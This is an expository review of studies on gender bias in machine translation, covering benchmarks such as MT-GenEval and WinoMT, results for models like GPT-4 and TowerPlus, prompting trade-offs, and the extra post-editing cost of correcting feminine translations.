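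*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses English sentences from Wikipedia, which professionals translated into eight languages. In one part of the test, 600 items form pairs that differ only in gender. For example, one sentence contains "Many of her short stories" and the other "Many of his short stories". A system gets credit only if it translates both correctly. While making these pairs, one human annotator showed a bias by changing "nurse" to "male nurse" for a man, although the English word was already neutral.

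The other part has 1,100 sentences in which only an earlier sentence reveals the person's gender. In one passage, "she continued her career" at a factory after the war, and the next sentence refers to the same woman as the "chief brigadier". Professional translators judged three commercial systems' translations of a sample of 600. Depending on the language and system, between 50.5 and 61.3 per cent of the translations had the right gender, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training a research model on groups of neighbouring sentences raised its accuracy in German from 66.7 to 73.6 per cent on an automatic measure, so part of the problem was that systems were not built to use earlier sentences.

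Natural sentences also revealed a problem that WinoMT can't detect. When Currey and colleagues compared BLEU scores for the paired sentences, the masculine versions scored 9.6 points higher on average, although there was almost no difference in Arabic. Wrongly gendered words account for some of this gap. But when a German speaker examined the pairs with the largest differences, most of the translations also differed in parts that had nothing to do with gender. One research model translated "I wanted my father back" as "I wanted my father", which is nearly right, but translated the same sentence about a mother as "I took care of my mother".

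MT-GenEval's automatic score marks a translation as wrong only if it contains a word found solely in the reference translation for the other gender, so even an empty translation gets full marks. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, therefore also required at least one word of the correct gender. They tested Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, on the sentences whose gender clue is in the preceding text. With the sentence alone, 47.0 per cent of its translations were right. Adding the preceding text raised this to 67.5 per cent, and stating the person's gender in the instruction raised it to 72.9 per cent.

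Some of the remaining failures are not gender errors. The stricter score counts a correct synonym as wrong if the human translator didn't use it, and it can count the "le" in a French date as a masculine word referring to the person. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the scores. When the clue was already in the sentence, repeating it in the instruction still raised the score from 59.2 to 65.2 per cent, which suggests that the model had not fully used the clue in the sentence.

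Translation into English can be much easier, especially when only one person's gender is involved. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) tested such passages in December 2023, including some from genderless languages where a noun like "aunt" gives the gender. GPT-4 was right 99.1 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent in the worst combination of language, gender and type of passage. All seven systems tested did worse when the correct pronoun was "she".

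### Separating the default from the evidence

A system can translate the gender correctly without using the pronoun. One that makes every housekeeper a woman will be right whenever the sentence says "she". To detect this, *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) pairs WinoMT sentences that are identical except for "he" and "she". A pair counts as correct only if both translations have the right gender, so a system that ignores the pronoun scores zero. OPUS-MT, an older system, got the gender right in 42.6 per cent of individual sentences but in only 6.1 per cent of pairs.

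In March 2026, Manna and colleagues added a measure called "Prior Bias", the split between masculine and feminine forms that a model produces when nothing in the sentence indicates gender. They calculate it from the test of sentences with "they" described earlier. A high masculine share combined with a low pair score suggests that the model defaults to masculine forms even when the sentence contradicts them.

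They used these measures to compare two designs. Older neural translators usually have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Most current language models have only a decoder, which treats the instruction, the source and the translation as one continuous text. The three decoder-only models in the study are Llama 2, a general-purpose model; TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on text that included translations; and TowerInstruct, which is TowerBase fine-tuned on instructions for translation tasks. The table gives percentages for English into Italian.

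| Model | Women correct | Men correct | Pairs correct | Masculine when unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.3 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 22.6 | 78.4 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 52.0 | 72.9 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| OPUS-MT (older design) | 20.6 | 70.1 | 6.1 | not measured |
| NLLB-200 (older design) | 41.8 | 79.6 | 30.2 | not measured |
| mBART (older design) | 46.5 | 83.2 | 38.5 | not measured |

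TowerInstruct, the newer design, was about as accurate overall as NLLB-200 (58.6 and 57.0 per cent), although it has 7 billion parameters and the version of NLLB-200 in the study has 600 million. The older mBART did slightly better than both, with 60.9 per cent.

Extra training on translation text didn't help either, but instruction tuning more than doubled the accuracy for women and almost tripled the share of correct pairs. For women in counter-stereotyped jobs, accuracy rose from 9.9 per cent in Llama 2 to 40.9 per cent in TowerInstruct. Some of this gain was offset by a fall of about 8 points in accuracy for men. The pair score is better evidence of real progress, because a model can't raise it simply by using more feminine forms.

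In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, published in November, the same team (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. TowerPlus, a translation model with 9 billion parameters, got 64.3 per cent of the pairs right in Italian and 87.0 per cent in Spanish. The Italian score is far above mBART's 38.5, so the March finding about older designs no longer holds for the best models of this kind. But TowerPlus also had the strongest masculine default of all the models in the study, choosing the masculine for 89.1 to 92.8 per cent of people of unstated gender, depending on the language. In the March study, models that used the pronoun better also had a weaker masculine default, but the TowerPlus results show that the two do not always improve together.

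### How a default can outweigh a pronoun

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's choice depends on its default for the job and on the weight it gives to the pronoun:

odds of masculine = default odds × weight of the evidence

If the model makes 90 per cent of doctors masculine when it has no other information, its default odds are 9 to 1. Suppose that the pronoun "her" multiplies the odds of the feminine by 5. The odds of the masculine then fall to 9 to 5, a probability of 64 per cent, and a decoder that picks the more probable form will still write "el doctor" every time.

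The same weight can be enough for a different job. Suppose the default for a housekeeper is 4 to 1 in favour of the feminine. "He" multiplies the odds of the masculine by 5, which brings them to 5 to 4 in its favour, so the model gets both the male and the female housekeeper right, but only the male doctor. This fits the results for Llama 2, where 73 per cent of the correct pairs involved jobs associated with women.

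If better training raises the weight of the pronoun from 5 to 20, the odds of the masculine for the woman doctor fall to 9 to 20, and the model correctly chooses the feminine. But its default hasn't changed, so when a sentence contains no evidence of gender, the odds of the masculine are still 9 to 1. TowerPlus fits this description.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues observed a similar pattern in 128 sampled Spanish translations of a sentence about a mechanic. With "he" in the English, OPUS-MT always made the mechanic masculine. With "she", it used the feminine in 43 of the 128 translations, but the masculine was still more common. With "they", it never used the feminine. The researchers also altered the model to weaken its associations between jobs and gender. In Ukrainian, this corrected the error in the "she" sentence, making the mechanic feminine in every translation. It also switched the mechanic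 to feminine in every translation of the "they" sentence, where the English gives no gender and the model had to guess.

In their November study, Manna and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that let a pronoun affect the translation. They focused on attention heads, small components that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. They ranked the heads by how strongly each responded to "he" or "she" as the model wrote the job title, then switched off the highest-ranked ones.

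In TowerInstruct's Italian translations, switching off 4 of its 1,024 attention heads changed 74.3 per cent of the correct feminine choices to masculine, but only 9.5 per cent of the correct masculine choices to feminine. Switching off up to 20 heads at random had hardly any effect. The feminine choices therefore depended on the pronoun much more than the masculine ones did. The same imbalance appeared in French and Spanish and in the other two models, though the effect was smaller in TowerPlus. The researchers chose heads only by how directly they responded to the pronoun, so other parts of the models may also carry information about gender.

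Current commercial systems can still make these errors. On July 26, 2026, the researchers gave ChatGPT two sentences in which a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because "he" or "she" helped clean the room. In both, it translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine "la governante". The sentence with "he" is harder to translate because the masculine "il governante" usually means a ruler, so a correct translation needs another noun, such as "domestico". A single example can't show how often ChatGPT makes such errors, but it shows that stereotypes can also override evidence that a person is a man.

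### What better reading cannot settle

Almost all the sentences in tests like WinoMT state the gender, so these tests don't show how often systems mistranslate a stated gender compared with how often they have to guess one. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, counted both in natural English sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations. They call it an "error" when the translation changes a stated gender, and a "bias" when it adds a gender that the English doesn't state. They accept that a single guess can be a good translation, and look for bias in the imbalance between masculine and feminine guesses.

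| | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Stated feminine, kept | 104 | 88 |
| Stated feminine, made masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Stated masculine, kept | 173 | 165 |
| Stated masculine, made feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Unstated, made masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Unstated, made feminine | 35 | 29 |

In one of the errors, a speaker describes women who had to leave work when they married because their husbands "wouldn't let them work". Both systems translated "them" as the masculine "li", even though the word clearly refers to the women.

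Almost all the errors translated women as men, but errors were far less common than guesses. Rescigno and colleagues found 250 guesses in each system's translations, compared with 8 errors by TowerInstruct and 27 by mBART. These counts cover only the people whom the researchers could match between the two languages, and about half of the English mentions had no gendered counterpart in the Italian. Correcting all 8 of TowerInstruct's errors would still leave 215 masculine guesses.

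A system that could use the whole talk might find the right gender for some of these people. But if a speaker mentions "a friend" and never indicates the friend's gender, a system that must choose between a masculine and a feminine Italian noun can only follow its default.

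## Large language models translating from genderless languages

A general-purpose language model can use everything in a conversation as context, and its user can tell it how to handle unspecified gender. But when somebody only pastes in "o bir doktor" and asks for English, the model has no context or instructions about gender, so the choice of pronoun again depends on its default.

### ChatGPT in 2023

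Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) ran an early test in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*. They took 50 common occupations from US labour statistics, put each into a sentence with a genderless pronoun in Bengali and five other languages, and asked the free version of ChatGPT to translate the sentences into English. They repeated the Bengali test on ten different days and ran the other languages once.

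| Source language | "He" | "She" | "He/she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Persian | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Malay | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Tagalog | 39 | 9 | 2 |
| Thai | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Turkish | 39 | 8 | 3 |

The pronoun for the other four Bengali occupations varied during the first few days. ChatGPT never used "they" in any of the languages. Its share of "she" ranged from 16 to 26 per cent, no better than the roughly 25 per cent that Caliskan and her earlier co-authors got from Google Translate in 2016 with a similar list.

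Ghosh and Caliskan then added context with 64 Bengali passages in which a person gets up, does something such as cooking or brushing their teeth, and goes to work in one of eight occupations. When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT used "she" for all eight occupations, including the doctor, who had been "he" in the simpler sentence. The context changed the doctor's pronoun only because a stereotype about housework outweighed one about medicine.

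When translating into Bengali, ChatGPT rendered the singular "they" in "They are a doctor" as a plural pronoun, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Bengali pronouns don't mark gender, but they do mark respect, so a translation can still treat men and women unequally. ChatGPT used the respectful form for people called "he" in the English and an ordinary form for those called "she".

### Two people and one pronoun

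*Translate With Care* tests whether models use evidence of a person's gender when they translate. A sentence about a lone doctor can't test this because it contains no such evidence. The researchers wrote 3,950 short scenarios in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Most mention a man and a woman and then refer to one of them with a genderless pronoun. The researchers sorted the scenarios by what a careful translator could infer.

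In 1,567 scenarios, the correct pronoun can be inferred logically. For example, if Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the pronoun should be "she". In 1,593 others, the pronoun can't be inferred, but a stereotype might influence the translator's choice, as when Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. The remaining 790 offer neither evidence nor an obvious stereotype, as when Laura and Mike go shopping and one buys a hat.

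A wrong guess does more damage when the text mentions both a man and a woman than in an isolated sentence about a doctor, because readers may think the sentence is about the other person. GPT-4 and Google Translate both wrote that "he" runs faster, so an English reader would think Adam is faster than Sally. In another scenario, a brother and sister work in the same office and one of them gets a promotion. If the translator picks "he", readers will think the brother was promoted.

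The researchers tested Google Translate, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and four open translation models. The table gives the percentage of translations with each pronoun for Google Translate and GPT-4.

| System and type of scenario | "He" | "She" | "They" | "One" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, logic decides | 85.2 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google, stereotype possible | 75.3 | 19.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Google, no evidence or stereotype | 68.2 | 29.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
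| GPT-4, logic decides | 54.3 | 44.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4, stereotype possible | 60.2 | 22.3 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, no evidence or stereotype | 49.9 | 32.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |

When the correct pronoun can be determined logically, it is "he" in about 52 per cent of cases. Google Translate was right 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than always answering "he", while GPT-4 was right 89 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had generated most of the English sentences on which the test was based, but it did just as well on those written by people, so familiarity with the material doesn't explain its score.

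GPT-4 was good at inferring gender, but it still guessed when the text gave no clues. Even where no stereotype applied, it used "he" about 1.5 times as often as "she", which is a masculine default. Where a stereotype was possible, the ratio rose to 2.7.

The ratio also varied by topic. In scenarios about leadership, Google chose "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 did so 4.3 times as often. For traditionally masculine interests such as sports cars, the ratios were 5.4 for Google and 4.8 for GPT-4. For professional success, they were 4.3 and 3.2, which puts GPT-4 below the four to six times that the paper's summary reports for both systems on leadership and professional success. Both systems preferred "he" even for traits people associate with women, such as kindness, though GPT-4's ratio was only 1.5.

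The researchers scored GPT-4 as right in only about 2 per cent of the undecidable cases, which makes it look worse than it was. They accepted only "one", as in "Sally and Adam are rivals. One runs faster," and rejected "they" because it usually reads as a plural after two people. That is fair for these sentences, but few English writers would use "one" this way without being told to, and "they" at least avoids assigning a gender.

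### What fine-tuning changed, and what it cost

The researchers also fine-tuned mBART-50, an open translation model far smaller than GPT-4. They began with 1,810 scenarios about named people and tripled that number by reordering the names and changing the punctuation. The 1,914 test scenarios included titles, family roles and two languages (Estonian and Azerbaijani) that were absent from the training examples.

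Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy from about 17 to 87.6 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for GPT-4. Where a stereotype was possible, the original model used a neutral pronoun 0.7 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 93.4 per cent. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was about 90 per cent in Estonian and 82 per cent in Azerbaijani. A second version, fine-tuned only on Indonesian, still scored 78.3 per cent across all six languages.

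The fine-tuned model also got better at using evidence, so it had not simply learned to write "one" everywhere. In cases where logic determines the answer, its accuracy rose from about 42 to 79 per cent, although GPT-4 was still more accurate, at about 88 per cent.

The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4 comes entirely from the undecidable cases, where the comparison is uneven. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples with the required answer, while GPT-4 had to produce an unusual use of "one" without that training. The examples also nearly always involve two people, so the result doesn't establish that the model would handle "o bir doktor" any better, since "One is a doctor" would be a poor translation.

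General translation quality also fell. On a broad collection of ordinary sentences, the model's BLEU score dropped from 0.15 to 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. Its COMET score, which uses a trained model to estimate translation quality, fell in all six languages. A developer would have to decide whether better pronouns justify slightly worse translations of everything else, including the many sentences that don't mention a person.

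### Turkish sentences with no pronoun

For *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal (2024) collected 1,734 Turkish sentences without a subject pronoun from film subtitles. Each expresses anger, pride, fear, joy, sadness or shame, and the wider dialogue shows that about half the people referred to are women. The researchers translated every sentence twice, first alone and then with enough dialogue to reveal the person's gender.

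A translation of an isolated sentence counted as correct if it offered "he/she" or "he/she/it", or left the pronoun out. In the dialogue, the pronoun had to match the person's gender or be left out.

| System | Left gender open, no context (%) | Correct with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 72.2 | 52.5 |
| Gemini | 28.2 | 95.1 |
| DeepL | 23.1 | 91.9 |
| ChatGPT | 3.4 | 98.0 |

Of the four systems, ChatGPT made the best use of evidence about a person's gender, but it was also the worst at indicating when there was none. For isolated sentences about anger, pride and fear, nearly all its gendered pronouns were "he". In the researchers' examples, it used "she" for a crying person and "he" for a very angry one. Gemini and Google Translate favoured "he" for all six emotions. DeepL did too in most cases, but it used "she" noticeably more often for sadness.

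Google Translate's results show the opposite pattern, probably because the first column partly measures a product feature, showing both genders for a short sentence, which requires no understanding of the person described. When the dialogue indicated the person's gender, Google did little better than chance. Its F₁ score was 0.669 for "he" and 0.144 for "she". On a set with equal numbers of men and women, a program that always answered "he" would score about 0.667 for "he" and 0 for "she".

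These subtitles come from a public collection that developers often use to train translation systems, so some of the systems' training data may have included the dialogues. That could inflate the scores for translation with context. It would not explain the gap between ChatGPT's two scores, because the isolated sentences come from the same films.

### From Basque into Spanish and French

The newest evidence on translation from genderless languages comes from *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, published in March 2026. The researchers translated the WinoMT sentences into Basque, corrected them by hand and adapted details such as currency and emergency numbers to local use. Basque pronouns have no gender, so sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became identical, which left 1,827 distinct sentences. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp,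 then translated these into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French.

The study expresses masculine overuse as a ratio:

score = (masculine share of translations / men's share of the job) − 1

A score of 0 means that the share of masculine translations equals the share of men in the job, and a score of 1 means that it is twice as large. Converting the scores back to percentages gives the approximate share of masculine translations, averaged over the systems, for four of the jobs with the highest scores.

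| Job | Women in the job | Masculine in Spanish | Masculine in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5 | 85 | 90 |
| Tailor | 92.7 | 98 | 99 |
| Receptionist | 89.3 | 93 | 95 |
| Hairdresser | 86.2 | 95 | 95 |

The same conversion produces an impossible 104 per cent for cashiers in Spanish, so these figures are rough. They are still far too high to reflect the workforce, though Spanish and French grammar accounts for part of the excess. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

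In Spanish, GPT-5's use of gender matched the workforce more closely than any other system's. The correlation between the gender it used and each gender's share of the job was 0.49, which accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4's correlation was 0.19, which accounts for about 4 per cent, and it was among the systems furthest from the actual figures for housekeepers. NLLB-200, an older model dedicated to translation, reached 0.44, so newer or more general models did not reliably match the workforce more closely.

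Training on Basque made a bigger difference. Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.22 in Spanish, while Latxa, a version of the same model adapted to Basque, had 0.41. The higher correlation is progress if the aim is to match local employment, but Latxa is still guessing, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a translator should not guess at all.

The researchers also tested translation into Basque, which doesn't require a system to choose a gender. They made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared the quality of the Basque translations. From Spanish, the scores for the two versions differed by less than half a point on a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. From English, the largest gap was 1.5 points, in favour of the feminine version.

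Of the 60 comparisons across both languages and two quality measures, 5 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about 3, so this is little evidence that models understand sentences about women less well. Currey and colleagues had found a much larger gap, 9.6 BLEU points, when translating from English mainly into languages that mark gender. Basque gives a system far fewer chances to get a gender wrong, which may explain much of the difference.

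The evidence on translation from genderless languages covers models from ChatGPT in early 2023 to those released in 2025, so it doesn't show how models released in 2026 translate from Turkish or Basque. The problem persists in translation from English, where Manna and colleagues found a strong masculine default in TowerPlus.

### What instructions change

Most people who use a language model to translate ask only for a translation. They could also ask for neutral wording, for every possible version, or for a warning that the gender is unknown. Researchers have tested variants of all three requests.

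In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 natural sentences in Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian together with English translations. They asked it for all-feminine, all-masculine and all-neutral rewrites of each translation. The prompt included the steps, sample vocabulary and three worked examples. A rewrite counted as correct only if it matched a human version exactly.

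When only pronouns needed changing, GPT-4 succeeded in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the kind of rewrite. For gender-neutral rewrites, the success rate was 96 to 99 per cent. GPT-4 could therefore produce "they" almost every time it was asked to, although ChatGPT had never used it unprompted in Ghosh and Caliskan's test a year earlier.

If the English translation contains "she" but no gendered noun, the translator must have added the gender, because these source languages have no gendered pronouns. The model can then change every pronoun without working out whom each one refers to. Gendered nouns make the task harder because the source may specify their gender. The Turkish "kardeş" means a brother or a sister, so "sister" in the English is a guess that the model should vary. But "kız kardeş" specifies a sister, so "sister" and any "she" that refers to her must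 stay. The model therefore has to compare the translation with the source and work out whom each pronoun refers to.

In sentences with gendered nouns, accuracy mostly fell to between 50 and 80 per cent, and in one Finnish category to 34 per cent. Exact matching exaggerates the drop, because it counts "Ms." as an error where the human wrote "Mrs.". But a Turkish speaker examined the errors and found that more than half involved a noun that GPT-4 should have changed but didn't.

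GPT-4 also changed translations it should have left alone. When the source stated everyone's gender, no change was needed, and GPT-4 correctly made none 80 to 89 per cent of the time for three of the languages, but only about 54 per cent of the time for Persian. A typical mistake turned a man's coat into "their coat", which is harmless in most texts but removes information the author gave.

*FairTranslate* (2025) found a similar trade-off from English into French. As its prompts explained inclusive language more fully, four language models translated inclusive sentences better and ordinary masculine and feminine ones worse. The masculine scores fell the most. The gap between the groups narrowed, but partly because translations for the best-served group got worse.

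*Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (Miao, Zhu and Jiang, 2026) shows the same trade-off in models from 2026. The paper studies assistants that turn an English message into a short note in another language and then delete the original. If a customer called Taylor Lin writes "I was exhausted", a Spanish note has to use the masculine "agotado" or the feminine "agotada". Five models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families used a single form in 74 per cent of such notes in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

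The models also guessed details other than gender. Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother, and when the English didn't specify, the models chose one of them 78 per cent of the time. In Japanese, where marking seniority is optional, they marked it in only 14.5 per cent of notes.

Miao and colleagues then gave the models six short examples and told them to check whether the message stated the detail and, if it did not, to write both forms, as in "agotado/a". Across all the gender and family details, the share of notes with an unsupported single form fell from 59 to 4 per cent in the largest Qwen model and from 45 to 8 per cent in the largest Gemma. The smallest model largely failed to follow the instruction, and its share fell only from 58 to 54 per cent.

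The instruction also made the models' notes vague about details the messages had given. Even when a message stated the detail, for instance with "she/her" after the name, a quarter of the notes left it unspecified. Without the six examples, that figure rose to 47 per cent. A brief request to "keep it neutral", which an ordinary user would probably type, may therefore hide a woman's stated gender almost as readily as it prevents a wrong guess.

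Asking the models directly gave the best results. The same five models, given the English message and the option to answer "not stated", identified a stated detail 90 per cent of the time. Their error rate implies that they supplied an unstated detail less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet when they wrote notes from messages that left the detail out, they committed to a single form more than half the time. They could evidently detect that the information was missing, but did not act on it when asked to translate.

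## Who bears the cost of a wrongly gendered translation

When a system guesses "he" for a woman, either somebody corrects the translation or the mistake stays in it. Correction takes time and sometimes money, and researchers can measure both. An uncorrected mistake misinforms readers about one person, and it may also strengthen what they already believe about women and work. People often claim this effect on beliefs without testing it. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), for example, states that biased translations reinforce assumptions about what men and women can do. It relies on earlier studies for this claim, because its own experiments tested translation systems and not their readers.

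Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, found that this is typical. Of the 105 papers they reviewed on gender in machine translation, only 24 involved people in assessing bias, and in 18 of those, the people only judged a system's output. The team therefore ran an experiment on the work of correcting translations.

### Correcting towards the feminine and towards the masculine

The 88 participants post-edited (corrected by hand) Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sample of 250 sentences, they produced one version with feminine forms for the people mentioned and one with masculine forms. Each participant edited about 15 sentences into the feminine and about 15 different sentences into the masculine. None of them knew the purpose of the study.

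The researchers recorded editing time and HTER, the number of changes per 100 words needed to turn the machine translation into the corrected version. Most of the sentences came from MT-GenEval, the collection based on Wikipedia. One sample came from TED talks in which speakers describe themselves, as in "I immediately began to doubt myself". Times are in hours and minutes for 250 sentences, and F and M are the feminine and masculine versions.

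| Sample | Time, F | Time, M | Edit rate, F | Edit rate, M | Sentences changed, F | Sentences changed, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, TED speakers | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender unstated | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unstated | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 | 93 |
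| German, gender unstated | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unstated, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 | 64 |

On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones, about 35 seconds a sentence compared with 16, and needed 3.2 times as many edits. Most masculine sentences needed no change, because Google Translate had already used masculine forms.

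The gap was smallest where the English stated the person's gender. Even there, the feminine versions took 36 per cent longer and needed 58 per cent more edits than the masculine ones, so the errors that WinoMT detects also take someone time to correct. Where the English left gender open, professionals working in Italian needed nearly three times as long for the feminine versions as for the masculine.

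The last sample involved high-school students instead of professional translators, and bias gave them almost the same amount of extra work. Both groups spent about 100 minutes longer on the feminine version than on the masculine one and made about 11 more edits per 100 words. The relative gap in edits was still much larger for the students, at 636 per cent compared with about 200 per cent for the professionals, because the students made very few edits to the masculine version. The professionals also improved clumsy wording in both versions, while the students changed little except gender.

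The researchers recorded zero time for any sentence a participant left unchanged, even though the participant still had to read it. This understates the time for the masculine versions most, because participants left an average of 186 of those sentences unchanged, compared with 29 of the feminine ones. If reading each unchanged sentence took five seconds, the average time would be about 2:29 for the feminine versions and 1:24 for the masculine ones, so the feminine versions would take 1.8 times as long.

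The experiment also covers only one system and three target languages, all of which mark gender. Correcting the gender of one woman in an Italian sentence can require changes to a noun, an article, an adjective and a participle. Correcting an English translation of "o bir doktor" may only require changing "he" to "she", which would probably take less effort. Every test sentence mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to show, as in a biography or a CV, but many ordinary texts mention few people.

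The results may understate the work involved, because the participants knew which gender to produce. A real translator may have to find out, and a user who can't read Italian won't see the mistake. Savoldi and colleagues consider their results conservative for people with weaker language skills. They also left out systems such as ChatGPT, which a user can tell the person's gender in advance. Doing so should reduce the work but not eliminate it, since Gemma 3 still got more than a quarter of MT-GenEval's context-dependent sentences wrong when Merx and colleagues stated the gender in the instruction.

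### The customer's money or the translator's time

A woman who translates her own biography spends her own time correcting the gender errors. If she hires a translator, the cost depends on how the agency sets its prices. Savoldi and colleagues calculated this cost for an Italian sample of average length, 5,629 words, at a full translation rate of 9 cents a word.

Some agencies base the price of post-editing on the edit rate. In the price list the researchers used, post-editing costs 35 per cent of the full price when the edit rate is 10 or less, and 40 per cent when it is between 10 and 20. For professionals working in Italian, the edit rate averaged 10.92 for feminine text and 4.60 for masculine text. The feminine text would therefore cost €202.63 and the masculine text €177.30, a difference of about €25, or 14 per cent.

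That difference depends heavily on the price bands, because 10.92 is just over the boundary. If the agency priced the three Italian samples separately, two would cost the same in both versions, since their edit rates are all below 10. The €25 is an example of how a cost can reach the customer, not an estimate of what women generally pay.

Other agencies charge a flat rate per word. The customer then pays €177.30 for either version, and the translator does the additional work without extra pay. Recorded editing time in the three Italian samples averaged 163 minutes for the feminine and 92 for the masculine, so the translator would earn about €65 an hour for the feminine and €116 for the masculine. Real earnings would be lower because the recorded times exclude reading. Charging by the edit rate would raise the feminine figure only to about €75.

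Any translator who takes the job, man or woman, bears this loss, though 77 per cent of the professional translators in the study were women. The researchers also warn that translators who are paid the same for more work may make fewer corrections than the text needs. The cost extends beyond texts about women, because some writers use feminine forms for people in general to avoid a masculine default.

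### Why automatic scores did not predict the effort

Estimating this effort with a program would be much cheaper for developers. The test collections contain a feminine and a masculine human translation of each sentence, so a program can calculate the output's BLEU score against each and take the difference. Savoldi and colleagues compared that difference with the difference in human effort, sentence by sentence. The correlations were −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time per word. A negative correlation is expected, because a higher BLEU score should mean less to correct, but these account for less than 4 per cent of the variation. COMET, which scores translations with a trained model, did no better.

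BLEU's method explains part of this. It counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with a human translation. A wrongly gendered noun in the middle of an otherwise matching passage breaks ten of those runs: the word itself, two pairs, three runs of three words and four runs of four. If the surrounding words already differ from the human translation, the same noun breaks only one. A post-editor makes a single correction in either case. COMET's weakness is that it is less sensitive to small differences in form, such as the one between "amigo" and "amiga".

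Another reason time is hard to predict from the text is that a small edit can take a lot of thought. Even the two human measures, edits and time, correlated at only 0.54.

The design of the experiment probably weakened the correlations too. Different people corrected the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence, so their editing habits affect every comparison. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), the average edit rates of language-technology specialists and translators differed by more than 10 points, more than the average gap between feminine and masculine versions in this experiment. These differences largely even out over 250 sentences, but not for a single sentence.

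Averages for whole samples are more useful. The BLEU gap was 2.0 points for the Italian sentences that stated gender, 6.4 for the TED speakers and 9.2 for the sentences that left gender open. The extra effort increased in the same order. This pattern did not hold across languages. Spanish had the largest BLEU gap of the three, 11.0 points, but required the least additional work. The scores are also a poor measure of the size of the problem. In the Italian sample with unstated gender, the feminine BLEU score was 23 per cent lower than the masculine one, but correcting the feminine translations took three times as many edits.

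### Whether skewed output changes beliefs

Most experiments on what biased output does to its audience have used pictures. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people image search results in which they had manipulated the share of women, and immediately asked again. With everything in percentages, the later answers fitted this equation:

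new estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the images

Someone who first estimated 30 per cent would be expected to say about 32 per cent after seeing results with 10 per cent women, and about 38 per cent after seeing results with 90 per cent women. Even this large difference in the results therefore moved the estimate by less than 6 points. People had good prior knowledge to rely on, since official statistics accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in their first estimates. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might have a larger effect over time, but they measured only the immediate effect.

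Pictures had much more influence when people knew nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans image results for four unfamiliar trades, including lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). For each trade, participants saw either 90 per cent men or equal numbers of men and women. They named a woman as the more likely worker 31 per cent of the time after seeing mostly men and 58 per cent of the time after seeing equal numbers.

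Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after seeing balanced pictures than after seeing mostly male ones. The published statistics imply rates of roughly 64 and 39 per cent.

This effect is large, but it is expected when people have no other evidence to learn from. Someone who sees men in nine out of ten pictures of perukers can reasonably guess that most perukers are men. Most readers already have opinions about doctors and nurses, so the small shift that Kay and colleagues found is a better guide to the effect for familiar jobs.

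AI-generated pictures can have a similar influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. At first, they chose white men 32.4 per cent of the time. They then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of them white men, for 1.5 seconds at a time. Afterwards, they chose white men 38.2 per cent of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

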